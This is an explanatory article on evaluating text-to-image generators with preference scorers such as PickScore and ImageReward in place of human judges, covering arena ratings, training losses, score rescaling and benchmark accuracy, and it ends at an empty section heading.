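# Using two preference models in place of human judgement to evaluate text-to-image systems

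## Human preference for images and why it cannot be measured for every sample

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written description into a picture. Developers who compare two such models, or who decide which pictures to keep, want to know which pictures people would choose. Collecting human choices is slow and expensive, so people can judge only a small share of the pictures, and they often disagree. Researchers therefore score pictures with preference models, which are programs trained on past human choices. They commonly use two so that they can check one model's scores against the other's to find mistakes.

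### How one prompt leads to countless images

The text-to-image model is the *generator*, the written description is the *prompt*, and a single image made for a single prompt is a *sample*. Most current generators start from a grid of random noise and remove the noise in steps. An integer called the *random seed* fixes the starting noise. With the same prompt and settings, reusing a seed reproduces the image, and changing it gives a new one. A 32-bit seed allows about 4.3 billion starting points.

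Users can also change the *guidance scale*, which sets how hard the prompt pulls on the image. At each step the generator makes one prediction with the prompt, $v_{\text{prompt}}$, and one without it, $v_{\varnothing}$, and then combines them:

$$\hat v = v_{\varnothing} + w\,(v_{\text{prompt}} - v_{\varnothing})$$

Here $w$ is the guidance scale. At $w=1$ the generator follows the prediction made with the prompt, and larger values exaggerate the prompt's effect. The scale affects which images people prefer. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, logged the choices of users of a public image-making app and found that they usually preferred images from an early version of Stable Diffusion XL at a scale of 9 to images at a scale of 3.

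Even with every setting fixed, a prompt leaves most of the picture unspecified. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) quote a user's request for a "cat in red moccasins", which leaves out the breed, the room, the light and whether the result should be a photograph or a drawing. They used a language model to sort about 10,000 user prompts by how much they left to the generator, and it classified only 3,140 as ruling out unrequested additions.

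### From choices to ratings

*Human preference* here means which of two or more images for the same prompt people from a stated population would choose. The population matters because different projects ask very different people. Kirstain and colleagues used social media to recruit people who made pictures for their own purposes. Each user wrote a prompt, saw two images and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the losing image with a new one. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, hired annotators through a data-labelling company, trained them on written criteria and had them rank between four and nine images per prompt. Ranking $k$ images without ties yields $k(k-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so a single ranking of nine images gives 36.

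Public arenas collect choices on a much larger scale. On Arena, a website for comparing AI models, a visitor types a prompt, two unnamed generators each return an image, and the visitor votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the names appear only after the vote, and votes cast with the names showing do not count towards the rankings. Anyone can take part, so the voters are self-selected.

To turn such votes into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each generator $i$ a positive strength $p_i$. Chess players know a close relative of it as the Elo system, which writes the same strengths as ratings $R_i$ on a logarithmic scale:

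$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}, \qquad p_i = 10^{R_i/400}$$

Equal ratings predict an even split of votes. A 100-point lead predicts that the higher-rated generator wins 64% of votes, and a 400-point lead predicts 91%.

Elo and Bradley–Terry differ in how they find the ratings. Elo updates a rating after each contest by adding $K(S - P)$, where $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $P$ is the predicted chance of winning and $K$ sets the size of the step. Recent contests therefore count more, which suits chess players, whose form changes, but not generators whose weights stay fixed. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) gave this reason for dropping online Elo from Arena's predecessor for chatbots, and added that the site already had the full record of votes. The site switched to fitting all the Bradley–Terry ratings at once by maximum likelihood,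 which means choosing the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. The order of the votes then makes no difference, and a tie counts as half a win and half a loss. Many people still call the resulting numbers Elo scores.

### Cost

Suppose a researcher has 100 images for each of 100 prompts and wants to find the one people like best for each prompt. Comparing every pair takes $100 \times 99 / 2 = 4{,}950$ judgements per prompt, or 495,000 in all. A knockout tournament takes only 99 judgements per prompt, or 9,900 in all, because each comparison eliminates one image.

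Xu and colleagues needed two months to gather 136,892 compared pairs. At that pace, for 100 prompts and one version of one generator, the exhaustive search would take a little over seven months and the knockout four or five days. The knockout estimate is too low, because their annotators got many pairs out of each ranking, while a knockout has to collect its comparisons one at a time. It also assumes that one judgement per pair is enough.

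### Speed

Human judgement is too slow for training a generator to make images that people like. In each round of training, the generator produces a batch of images, receives a score for each one and adjusts its weights before producing the next batch. In the training runs of Ban and colleagues, each round had 48 prompts with 24 images per prompt, or 1,152 images, and a run lasted 150 rounds. If one person spent five seconds on each image, rating would take 96 minutes per round and ten days of continuous work per run, and 32 or 64 processors would be idle while the person rated.

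A larger staff would shorten each round, but nobody can judge the images in advance. The images of round 80 do not exist until round 79 has changed the generator, and votes on earlier images apply to an earlier version of the generator. Evaluation outside training has a milder form of this problem. Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, in *What Makes a Good Generated Image*, describe human evaluation as still the gold standard and observe that new models now arrive too quickly for human studies to keep up easily.

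### Disagreement between people

Enough money and people might reduce the practical obstacles of cost and speed, but they would not remove disagreement, because for many pairs of images there is no single answer to which one people prefer.

Xu and colleagues measured how often people prefer the same image, using 778 pairs from 40 prompts. Two annotators made the same choice 65.3% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Two researchers agreed 71.2% of the time, with a spread of 11 points either way, so the gap is weak evidence of a difference between the two groups. Pooling votes gave confusing results, as the annotators' majority choice matched a researcher's choice 73.4% of the time but a single annotator's only 53.9%. With so few prompts, the figures are best read as showing that two people agree roughly two thirds of the time.

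Disagreement between judges makes the knockout look much worse. As a rough model, suppose each judge independently picks the image that most people favour with probability $q$. Two judges then agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, so agreement of 65.3% implies $q \approx 0.78$. The best of 100 images has to win up to seven contests in a row. With one vote per contest, the probability of winning all seven is $0.78^7$, or about 17%. Five votes per contest raise this to about 57% but increase the number of judgements from 9,900 to 49,500. The model treats every pair as equally hard to judge, which is too pessimistic about the early rounds, where a good image will often meet an obviously bad one, and probably too optimistic about the last rounds.

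Who the judges are also matters. Parthasarathy and colleagues collected ratings from AI researchers and compared a subset with ratings from college students, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. Kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.70 depending on which aspect of the image was rated. They read this as significant agreement, and it is, but at the lower end a different panel could easily produce a different ranking.

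Another difficulty arises when the judge did not write the prompt. Kirstain and colleagues asked "experts", who were the researchers' friends and colleagues, to predict which image the original user had picked. They scored 68.0%, only 11.2 percentage points above random guessing under the same rules. Those rules gave half a point when either the user or the guesser, but not both, declared a tie.

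The outsiders did not know the user's intent. Someone who types "cat in red moccasins" may want a children's-book illustration and reject a flawless photograph. An outsider sees only the prompt and the two pictures, and will reasonably choose the photograph. More outside votes would converge on what outsiders like on average, which is worth measuring but differs from measuring what the user wanted. A reported accuracy against "human preference" therefore means little unless it is clear whose preference was measured.

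### What arenas had measured by late 2026

Human votes measure whole generators well. On 3 June 2026, Arena (2026) listed 66 image generators, ranked using 5,367,560 votes. The leader had 1,384 points with a margin of 6 either way, and many generators with longer records had margins of 3. By 29 November, the Arena (2026) leaderboard for art prompts covered 88 generators and used 953,510 votes from that category. A second public arena, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, gave the leading generator a margin of 9 points from 13,645 samples.

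These ratings provide little information about any particular image, because the Bradley–Terry formula has one strength per generator and no term for the prompt or the seed. On the November art board, the top generator had 1,422 points and the fifteenth had 1,258, a gap that predicts a 72% win rate for the leader. The fifteenth should therefore win more than a quarter of its contests with the leader, but the ratings cannot be used to predict which ones. The top two generators were only four points apart, so the formula predicts that each would win about half of their contests.

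Arenas reach their precision by pooling thousands of votes on different images from the same generator. They cannot do this for a single image, because an ordinary arena vote gives each of the two images only one person's verdict, and a second person might well have voted the other way. Most images receive no vote at all. In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its image models have generated more than 3 billion images. The votes in Arena's June total covered at most 11 million images from all companies combined.

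Arena ratings also combine everything a voter cares about into one number. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that the mix of prompts users happen to submit can hide systematic weaknesses. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines one such weakness, failure to follow the prompt. It breaks 310 long user prompts into about 30 yes-or-no questions each and uses an AI model to check the images of 11 generators against them. Of the 11, Recraft V4 ranked fourth for following the prompt but tenth with Arena's voters, while HunyuanImage 3.0 ranked tenth for following the prompt but fifth with the voters. People seem to forgive a missing detail in an attractive picture. This is not a flaw in the votes, which measure preference, but it means that a generator people prefer does not necessarily follow prompts well.

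### Earlier automatic measures

Researchers had automatic measures long before they had models of preference. The standard one was the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. It passes a set of generated images and a set of real photographs through an image-recognition network, summarises each set by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the network's features, and computes the distance between the two summaries:

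$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The subscripts stand for real and generated, and a lower FID is better. FID is calculated over whole sets of images, so it cannot rank two individual images. It also ignores the prompts, so shuffling the generated images among them would not change the score.

In two tests, FID did not rank generators the way people did. Kirstain and colleagues compared nine generator configurations on 100 photo captions and found a correlation of −0.900 between FID and human judgements, so FID nearly reversed the human order. This is partly because high guidance scales worsen FID, while people usually find the resulting images more pleasing. Xu and colleagues compared six generators and found a rank correlation of 0.09, which is almost no relation. The exact figures are uncertain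 because both tests used so few generators, but neither test gives any reason to trust FID as a guide to preference.

CLIP similarity takes the prompt into account. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for text and one for images, trained to place a picture and its caption close together in a shared vector space. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and it can be computed for a single image. In Xu and colleagues' test of six generators, it did better than FID, with a rank correlation of 0.60 with human rankings, though people ranked its top generator fourth. On individual pairs, it picked the image that people chose only 54.8% of the time, barely better than chance. CLIP learned to judge whether a caption fits a picture, and two images of a cat in red moccasins can fit the same caption equally well even if one of the cats has five legs.

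When nobody has measured human preference for a set of images, researchers can use a measurable *proxy* in its place, such as FID or CLIP similarity. These two were designed to measure realism and the match between text and image, so any relation to preference is a by-product. A preference model, or *scorer*, is also a proxy, but it is trained directly on human choices. ImageReward was trained on rankings that Xu and colleagues collected, and PickScore on the votes in Pick-a-Pic. *Seeing Through Preferences* (November 2026) divides the work between scorers and people in a way that is now typical. It reports ImageReward, PickScore and a third scorer, HPSv2, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, while three people ranked images for 100 samples from each. Automatic scores are the only evidence of what people would have chosen for the remaining four fifths.

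## How PickScore and ImageReward turn human choices into a score

Arena's Bradley–Terry ratings give each generator one strength. PickScore and ImageReward use the same formula but give a strength to each image for a given prompt. A neural network computes this strength from the prompt and the image, so it can score images that nobody has judged. Each network started as a general model of how text relates to pictures, and its developers then trained it to reproduce recorded human choices. The two scorers differ mainly in whose choices they learned from and how they combine the prompt with the image.

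### The choices behind PickScore

PickScore's training data came from the web app in which people judged images for their own prompts. Kirstain and colleagues piloted three formats: four images without ties, two images without ties, and two images with the option of a tie. They chose the last, which did best on user engagement and agreement between raters. Users got no list of criteria and picked the image they preferred.

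Open recruitment on social media can lead to careless answers, so the team required users to log in with a Gmail or Discord account. It banned people who judged implausibly fast or ran several copies of the app at once. It also capped each person at 1,000 interactions, a limit it raised from time to time.

The version of the data used for training has 583,747 examples from 4,375 users and 37,523 prompts. Each example consists of a prompt, two images and the user's verdict. The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and variants of Stable Diffusion XL, at various guidance scales. There are about 16 examples per prompt, but they are not independent. The app replaced only the losing image, so consecutive examples often share an image.

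Some prompts also occur far more often than others. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, found that 34.9% of the examples in Pick-a-Pic belong to prompts that occur more than 50 times, which make up only 4.7% of the distinct prompts. A network could do well in training by learning what people wanted for those few prompts. Kirstain and colleagues therefore weighted each example in inverse proportion to the frequency of its prompt. If a prompt has 60 examples, each counts one sixtieth as much as the example for a prompt that occurs once. Every prompt then has roughly the same total influence, and the heavily repeated prompts' share of that influence falls from about a third to about a twentieth.

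### From two vectors to a probability

PickScore's network is CLIP-H, a large version of CLIP. The score is the inner product of the vectors that its text and image encoders produce for the prompt $x$ and the image $y$, multiplied by a number $T$:

$$s(x,y) = E_{\text{txt}}(x)\cdot E_{\text{img}}(y)\cdot T$$

Apart from the factor $T$, this is the formula for CLIP similarity, which barely beat chance at predicting human choices. Training changes the encoders' weights but not the formula.

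The factor $T$ is called the temperature, and CLIP learns it along with its weights. The inner product is a cosine, so it always lies between −1 and 1, and two images for the same prompt often have nearly equal cosines. Multiplying by $T$ enlarges these small differences so that the model can make a confident prediction.

To predict which of two images a user will choose, PickScore applies a softmax, which turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

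$$\hat p_1 = \frac{e^{s(x,y_1)}}{e^{s(x,y_1)} + e^{s(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s(x,y_1)-s(x,y_2))}}$$

The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Suppose two images for "cat in red moccasins" have cosines of 0.22 and 0.21, and $T$ is 100. The scores are 22 and 21, the difference is 1, and the predicted probability that the user picks the first image is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. A difference of 0.5 would give 62%, and a difference of 2 would give 88%. If $T$ were 1, the probability for the same two images would be 50.2%.

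This is the Bradley–Terry formula with strengths $p_i = e^{s_i}$. One unit of score therefore equals $400/\ln 10$ (about 174) points on the rating scale Arena uses for generators.

### How a user's verdict changes the score

For training, Kirstain and colleagues wrote each verdict as a pair of target probabilities: $[1, 0]$ if the user chose the first image, $[0, 1]$ for the second and $[0.5, 0.5]$ for a tie. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the targets:

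$$L = p_1 \log\frac{p_1}{\hat p_1} + p_2 \log\frac{p_2}{\hat p_2}$$

A term whose target is 0 counts as 0.

In the example with a 73% prediction, the loss is 0.31 if the user chose the first image, 1.31 if they chose the second and 0.12 if they declared a tie. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. How strongly this pushes on the score difference is given by the gap between the predicted and target probabilities, $\hat p_1 - p_1$. The gap's size is 0.27 if the user chose the first image and 0.73 if they chose the second, so a confident wrong prediction changes the network much more than a correct one. A tie pulls the two scores together, because its loss is zero only when they are equal.

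Training ran for 4,000 steps of 128 examples each and took less than an hour on eight A100 processors. Those 512,000 examples amount to less than one full pass through the data, so the network had little opportunity to memorise individual choices. Every 100 steps, the team measured accuracy on 500 examples whose prompts were absent from the training set, and it kept the most accurate version.

Kirstain and colleagues also tried a loss closer to the one used to train CLIP. It compared the chosen image with every other image in the batch, including images made for other prompts. A scorer trained this way predicted users' choices less well, likely because most of these comparisons were too easy. Learning that a picture of a castle doesn't match a prompt for a cat does not help a network rank two pictures of cats.

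### The choices behind ImageReward

Xu and colleagues took prompts and images from DiffusionDB, a public collection with 1.8 million prompts written by Stable Diffusion users. To get a varied selection, they represented each prompt as a vector, linked it to its 150 nearest neighbours and repeatedly picked prompts according to how many of their neighbours remained unselected. They selected 10,000 prompts this way, of which 8,878 yielded valid annotations, with 136,892 compared pairs. Pick-a-Pic has a similar number of pairs per prompt, about 15, but more than four times as many prompts.

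Wu and colleagues found that about 15% of the prompts in DiffusionDB name the artist Greg Rutkowski and 28.5% contain "artstation", the name of a digital art website. Xu and colleagues' selection process should have reduced the number of near-duplicates, but such style words were still common in ImageReward's training prompts.

The annotators had not written the prompts, so Xu and colleagues gave them a detailed procedure. Applicants studied a manual and took a test, and those who agreed too little with the researchers and with other annotators were not hired. Inspectors checked each annotation and had someone else redo the invalid ones.

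An annotator first put the prompt into a category and flagged it if it was unclear or toxic. They then rated each image on seven-point scales for alignment (whether the image shows what the prompt describes), fidelity (whether objects look as they should) and overall satisfaction. The manual's examples of poor fidelity include a unicorn with more than one horn and a Spider-Man with more than two legs. The annotator also ticked boxes for specific faults, including violent or pornographic content, which the manual covers under a third criterion, harmlessness.

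The annotator then ranked the images by dragging them into five slots from best to worst. Each slot could hold at most two images, and images in the same slot counted as tied. Nine images in five slots always produce four ties, which leaves 32 of the 36 pairs as usable comparisons.

The manual also covered conflicts between the criteria. Fidelity and harmlessness usually outrank alignment, so a well-formed cat without moccasins should beat a five-legged cat wearing them. The exception is an image that matches the prompt clearly better and is only slightly worse otherwise. Such conflicts must have been common, since annotators found body problems, such as missing or duplicated limbs, in about 21% of images. ImageReward therefore learned from preferences that the researchers had partly decided in advance. This probably made the annotators more consistent, but a manual that put alignment first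 would have produced a different scorer from the same images.

### ImageReward's network and loss

ImageReward is built on BLIP, another model trained on images and their captions. CLIP compresses the whole picture into one vector and combines it with the prompt only in the final inner product, whereas BLIP's text encoder uses the image while processing the prompt. BLIP's image encoder divides the picture into patches and produces a vector for each. For each word, the text encoder computes a set of weights over the patches and adds the weighted average of their vectors to its representation of the word, a step called *cross-attention*. The representation of "red" can thus draw mostly on the patches that show the cat's feet. A small network at the end turns the result into a single number, $f(x,y)$.

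Cross-attention should help with prompts where it matters which object has which property, but Xu and colleagues did not isolate its effect. They trained a CLIP version in a similar way, which was about two percentage points less accurate. However, BLIP and CLIP also differ in their original training data, which they say may partly explain the gap.

For each pair in a ranking, let $y_h$ be the higher-ranked image and $y_l$ the lower-ranked one. The loss is

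$$L = -\log \sigma\big(f(x,y_h) - f(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the same curve that gave 73% for a difference of 1. In fact, this is PickScore's loss in another notation. The supplement to *HPSv3*, a paper on a later scorer, works through the algebra: when one image wins, the KL divergence and the logistic ranking loss both reduce to

$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{s_l - s_h}\right)$$

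where $s_h$ and $s_l$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected images. The only difference is in the ties. PickScore trains on them, while ImageReward's loss needs a winner and a loser. Where the two scorers disagree about an image, the main causes must therefore lie in the people, the instructions, the images and the networks.

Training ImageReward proved harder than training PickScore. The network soon overfitted, matching the training pairs so closely that it got worse at predicting new ones. Xu and colleagues responded by freezing some layers as they were in BLIP and adjusting only the rest. They tried several proportions and got the best accuracy with 70% of the transformer layers frozen. They also searched over learning rates and batch sizes because the results depended heavily on both, while Kirstain and colleagues did no such search for PickScore.

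| | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged | 4,375 users of a public app, on their own prompts | Paid, trained annotators, on other people's prompts |
| Their task | Pick one of two images or declare a tie | Rate each image for alignment, fidelity and harmlessness, then rank four to nine images |
| Size of the data | 583,747 training examples from 37,523 prompts | 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts, of which 6,399 pairs were for testing |
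| Backbone | CLIP-H: separate encoders and an inner product | BLIP: cross-attention and a small final network |
| Loss | KL divergence, ties included | Logistic ranking loss, without ties |

### Why a score means little by itself

Suppose that an image of a cat gets a PickScore of 22 and an image of a castle, made for a different prompt, gets 20. It does not follow that people like the cat more. Every comparison in the training data is between two images for the same prompt. If $c(x)$ is any number that depends only on the prompt, then

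$$\big(s(x,y_1) + c(x)\big) - \big(s(x,y_2) + c(x)\big) = s(x,y_1) - s(x,y_2)$$

Adding 5 to the score of every cat image would not change the predicted probabilities or the loss. Human choices therefore determine the differences between the scores of images for the same prompt, but not their average. That average is a by-product of the original CLIP or BLIP weights and how training changed them.

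A generator's average score can depend heavily on the prompts. Wu and colleagues built HPSv2, a scorer with PickScore's architecture, and used it on 20 generators with four styles of prompt. Eighteen of the 20 had a higher average for photographs than for concept art. The generators may be better at photographs, or HPSv2 may give higher scores to anything with a photographic prompt, and the training data is not enough to tell which. The effect is large enough to mislead, since Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.66 higher on photographs than on concept art, and the best generator on photographs beat it there by only 0.72.

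Averages are still useful for comparing generators on the *same* prompts, because $c(x)$ then adds the same amount to both averages and cancels. But the result may not hold for other prompts. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the generator Openjourney had a higher average ImageReward than DALL-E 2 on real users' prompts (0.26 against 0.21) but a much lower one on photo captions (−0.05 against 0.54). The term $c(x)$ cannot explain this reversal, because it shifts both generators' averages equally. Some of the reversal may be due to image size, since the images for the captions were smaller, but it is also plausible that DALL-E 2 was better suited to plain captions.

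### Why the two scores need rescaling

The scorers also use different scales, so an ImageReward of 0.3 and a PickScore of 21 for the same image cannot be compared. Average ImageReward scores for the six generators on users' prompts ran from −1.24 to 0.26. HPSv2, whose formula multiplies a cosine by 100, gave averages between about 23 and 28, and PickScore gives numbers of a similar size when $T$ is near 100.

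Score differences aren't directly comparable between the two models, even though both losses convert a difference of 1 into a 73% chance that the higher-scoring image is chosen. For PickScore, this is the chance that an app user picks the image for a prompt of their own, while for ImageReward it is the chance that a trained annotator following the manual ranks the image higher. The percentages may also be wrong, because an overconfident scorer produces larger differences from the same evidence.

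If a researcher adds the two scores, the one that varies more will dominate the total. Suppose that, among the images for one prompt, PickScore has a standard deviation of 0.4 and ImageReward has one of 1.0. Image A scores 0.8 higher than image B on PickScore and 1.0 lower on ImageReward, so B's total is 0.2 higher. But A's lead on PickScore is two standard deviations and its deficit on ImageReward is one. If the researcher divides each score by its standard deviation before adding, A's total is higher by 1.

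Ban and colleagues, in *Arena-T2I Hard*, apply this correction when they train generators on several scores at once. For each prompt, they generate 24 images and replace every raw score $r$ with

$$z = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are here the mean and standard deviation of that score over the 24 images. Subtracting the mean also removes the arbitrary level of the prompt. They combined PickScore with a checklist score for prompt-following in this way, and the resulting generator won 51.3% of comparisons with one trained on a plain weighted sum. That is a slim advantage. A weighted sum can evidently work about as well, but it needs suitable weights, and the authors describe these as very hard to find.

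Standardising within each prompt can exaggerate trivial differences. If a prompt's 24 images are almost identical, dividing by the tiny standard deviation of their scores makes those differences count as much as the difference between a good image and a ruined one. In their later paper on post-training, Ban and colleagues instead standardise each score using its mean and standard deviation over the whole batch of 48 prompts. They add up the standardised scores, then subtract each prompt's average, which removes differences in average score between prompts but still lets some prompts have a wider spread than others.

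None of this is needed to check whether two scorers pick the same image out of a pair, which is the simplest way to use them together. The result depends only on the sign of each scorer's score difference, and shifting or rescaling all of a scorer's scores doesn't change that sign.

### Later scorers

PickScore and ImageReward both date from 2023, and later scorers have mostly kept the training method while using more data and larger networks.

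HPSv2 appeared later the same year. Wu and colleagues hired 57 people, who made 798,090 choices among 433,760 images. The images included real photographs and the output of nine generators, a wider range than the Stable Diffusion family that earlier scorers had concentrated on. Wu and colleagues used ChatGPT to remove style words and contradictions from the DiffusionDB prompts. HPSv2 has a CLIP-H backbone and a loss of the same form as PickScore's, so it is similar to PickScore but trained on different people's choices.

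Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images). Their dataset has 1.17 million comparisons. Nine to 19 people judged each pair that the team had annotated, and of these pairs, the training set includes only those with very high agreement. HPSv3 also treats each score as uncertain. The network outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and the loss averages the predicted probability over the resulting range of scores. Its averages for 11 generators run from −0.24 to 10.55, a different scale from those of the older scorers. Its 1.5 million training pairs include 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic and 120,000 from ImageReward's data, so it is not a fully independent check on those scorers.

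UnifiedReward has a broader purpose. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban and colleagues describe version 2.0 as a vision-language model that produces a single score, meant to cover both how an image looks and how well it follows the prompt. Its training data include comparisons of two outputs and ratings of single outputs, and cover image editing and video as well as text-to-image generation.

The largest of these datasets belongs to Arena. For their paper on post-training, Ban and colleagues filtered out careless voters and poor prompts, then trained a scorer on around 5 million votes cast between 16 April 2025 and 7 June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators. The scorer is Qwen3.6-27B with one added layer that turns the model's internal state into a Bradley–Terry score. During training, they slightly altered the images' colours and brightness and added faint noise so that the scorer would depend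 less on these superficial properties. Like PickScore's users, the voters judge images for prompts they wrote themselves.

Researchers still use PickScore alongside newer scorers. In the same October 2026 paper, Ban and colleagues trained generators with PickScore as well as with their own scorer. Because anyone can download PickScore, they also chose it for the small version of their method that they intend other researchers to reproduce.

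## How well each scorer predicts human choices between images and between generators

Researchers use scorers to predict which of two images for the same prompt a person would choose, and to rank generators as people would, using results from many prompts. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of image pairs for which a scorer picks the image a person would choose, and it matters most for choosing the best of many images. A scorer that gets a third of pairs wrong may still rank generators correctly if its mistakes cancel out, while a more accurate scorer may rank them wrongly if its mistakes mostly favour one generator.

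### Accuracy on Pick-a-Pic

Kirstain and colleagues tested scorers on 500 pairs, each with a different prompt from a different user. PickScore scored 70.5% and ImageReward 61.1%.

These figures include half a point for each pair that only the scorer or only the user called a tie, so they are not plain percentages of correct answers. The team counted a prediction as a tie when the predicted probabilities for the two images differed by less than a threshold, which they tuned for each scorer on another 500 pairs.

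Ties also raise the score that pure guessing can earn. Suppose that a share $\tau$ of the users' verdicts are ties. Someone who guesses at random and never declares a tie earns 50% on average. Someone who declares a tie every time earns a full point for each real tie and half a point for everything else:

$$\tau + \frac{1-\tau}{2} = \frac{1+\tau}{2}$$

Kirstain and colleagues report a score of 56.8% for random guessing, which is exactly what a scorer would get by always predicting a tie if 68 of the 500 verdicts were ties. In that case, a scorer that never predicted a tie would have to be right on about 74% of the untied pairs to reach PickScore's 70.5%, and on about 63% to reach ImageReward's 61.1%.

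With only 500 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about plus or minus four points. PickScore's 9.4-point lead over ImageReward is too large to be explained by chance. The paper calls PickScore's performance superhuman, but its 2.5-point lead over the human experts, who scored 68.0%, could be due to chance.

### Accuracy on ImageReward's test set

ImageReward's own test set has 6,399 pairs from 466 prompts, with no ties, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Xu and colleagues chose prompts labeled by annotators who agreed relatively well with the researchers, which should make the labels more consistent than those in the training data. ImageReward picked the preferred image 65.1% of the time, about as often as two annotators agreed with each other (65.3%), so there was little room to do better at predicting a single annotator's choices.

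PickScore reached 62.9% on this test set according to Wu and colleagues, and 61.6% according to *HPSv3*, so ImageReward leads by two to four points. Because the two results for PickScore differ by 1.3 points on the same test set, a gap of about a point between two scorers in such tables means little.

### Why each scorer wins with its own judges

The lead changes between the two test sets, which suggests that each scorer learned something particular to its own judges, not that one is the better network. PickScore's users followed their own taste, while ImageReward's annotators followed a manual that usually put fidelity ahead of alignment. A user who asked for a cat in red moccasins could easily choose a picture that matches the request but has one slightly deformed paw, when the annotators would choose the other picture because of the paw.

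PickScore had two other advantages on Pick-a-Pic. The test images came from the same few generators as its training images, and some test users had probably also contributed training examples, because the data was split by prompt rather than by user.

Kirstain and colleagues list other possible causes of PickScore's lead, including network size, backbone and amount of data, but they did not try to separate their effects. These factors could explain why PickScore's lead is so large on its own data, but not why it falls behind on ImageReward's data.

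Comparing the scorers with CLIP-H, which was not trained on preferences, suggests how much each one's training carries over to the other's judges. CLIP-H scored 60.8% on Pick-a-Pic, only 0.3 points below ImageReward, so learning from annotators seems to have helped ImageReward very little in predicting app users' choices. On ImageReward's test set, *HPSv3* reports 57.1% for CLIP-H and 61.6% for PickScore, so some of what PickScore learned from app users also applied to annotators.

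Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, tested both scorers on a third group of judges. Their dataset, MHP, has 10,000 test pairs, each rated by three crowd workers. PickScore picked the image with the higher overall rating 69.5% of the time and ImageReward 67.5%. The workers also rated three aspects separately, and ImageReward did better on all three, with 75.3% against 70.9% for match to the prompt, 74.8% against 71.0% for aesthetics and 58.3% against 56.7% for quality of detail. Its lower overall result is therefore odd. Perhaps PickScore weighs the three aspects more as these workers did.

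### Newer generators and harder pairs

The 2023 tests mostly used images from Stable Diffusion and other generators of that time, and these images often had obvious faults. The test results are now mainly of historical interest, and the same scorers do worse on more recent images.

*HPSv3* has a test set, HPDv3, that adds high-quality photographs and images from newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3. PickScore scored 65.6% on it, down from 79.8% on the older HPDv2 test set, and ImageReward fell from 74.0% to 58.6%. The preferences in the new set are still predictable, since the HPSv3 scorer reached 76.9%, though it was trained on the same kind of data.

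The hardest of these tests, from *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), has 1,000 text-to-image pairs from generators including GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. ImageReward scored 54.0%. When *VIEScore2* (2026) repeated the test, ImageReward scored 53.0% and PickScore scored 57.4%. With 1,000 pairs the margin of error is about three points, so ImageReward's results were barely distinguishable from chance. Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model that compared the two images directly, scored 74.4%.

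Hu and colleagues conclude that the older scorers are "no longer reliable" on such prompts and generators. That is probably right, but their method of choosing pairs makes the scorers look worse than they would on ordinary pairs. Nine AI models judged each candidate pair twice, once in each order, and the team discarded every pair on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Three people then judged each remaining pair, and the team dropped those on which they disagreed widely or had no clear preference. Human judges agreed with each other 95.3% of the time on the pairs that were left, so the benchmark consists of pairs that people find easy to judge but AI models find hard. ImageReward would presumably be right more than 54% of the time on randomly chosen pairs from the same generators, because many of the discarded pairs would be easy for it too.

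*RubricRM* (2026) shows how much the choice of pairs matters. PickScore scored 57.6% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, ten points below the general-purpose model GPT-5.4, but 70.0% on GenAI-Bench, almost six points above GPT-5.4. On a version called GenAI-Bench-Verified, it scored 79.2%.

How often people agree with each other also limits how accurately a scorer can predict their choices. Wu and colleagues found that two people agreed on 78.1% of HPDv2 pairs and 65.3% of ImageReward pairs. PickScore's accuracy is close to both rates, at 79.8% on HPDv2 and 62.9% on ImageReward's test set.

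| Test set | Judges | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic (ties count half, guessing earns 56.8%) | App users, on their own prompts | 70.5% | 61.1% |
| ImageReward | Trained annotators | 61.6–62.9% | 65.1% |
| HPDv2 | Hired annotators | 79.8% | 70.6–74.0% |
| MHP, overall rating | Three crowd workers per pair | 69.5% | 67.5% |
| HPDv3 | Mostly nine to 19 people per pair | 65.6% | 58.6% |
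| Multimodal RewardBench 2 | Three professional annotators per pair | 57.4–57.6% | 53.0–54.0% |

*Where papers report different results for the same scorer and test set, the table gives the range.*

### Prompts with several requirements

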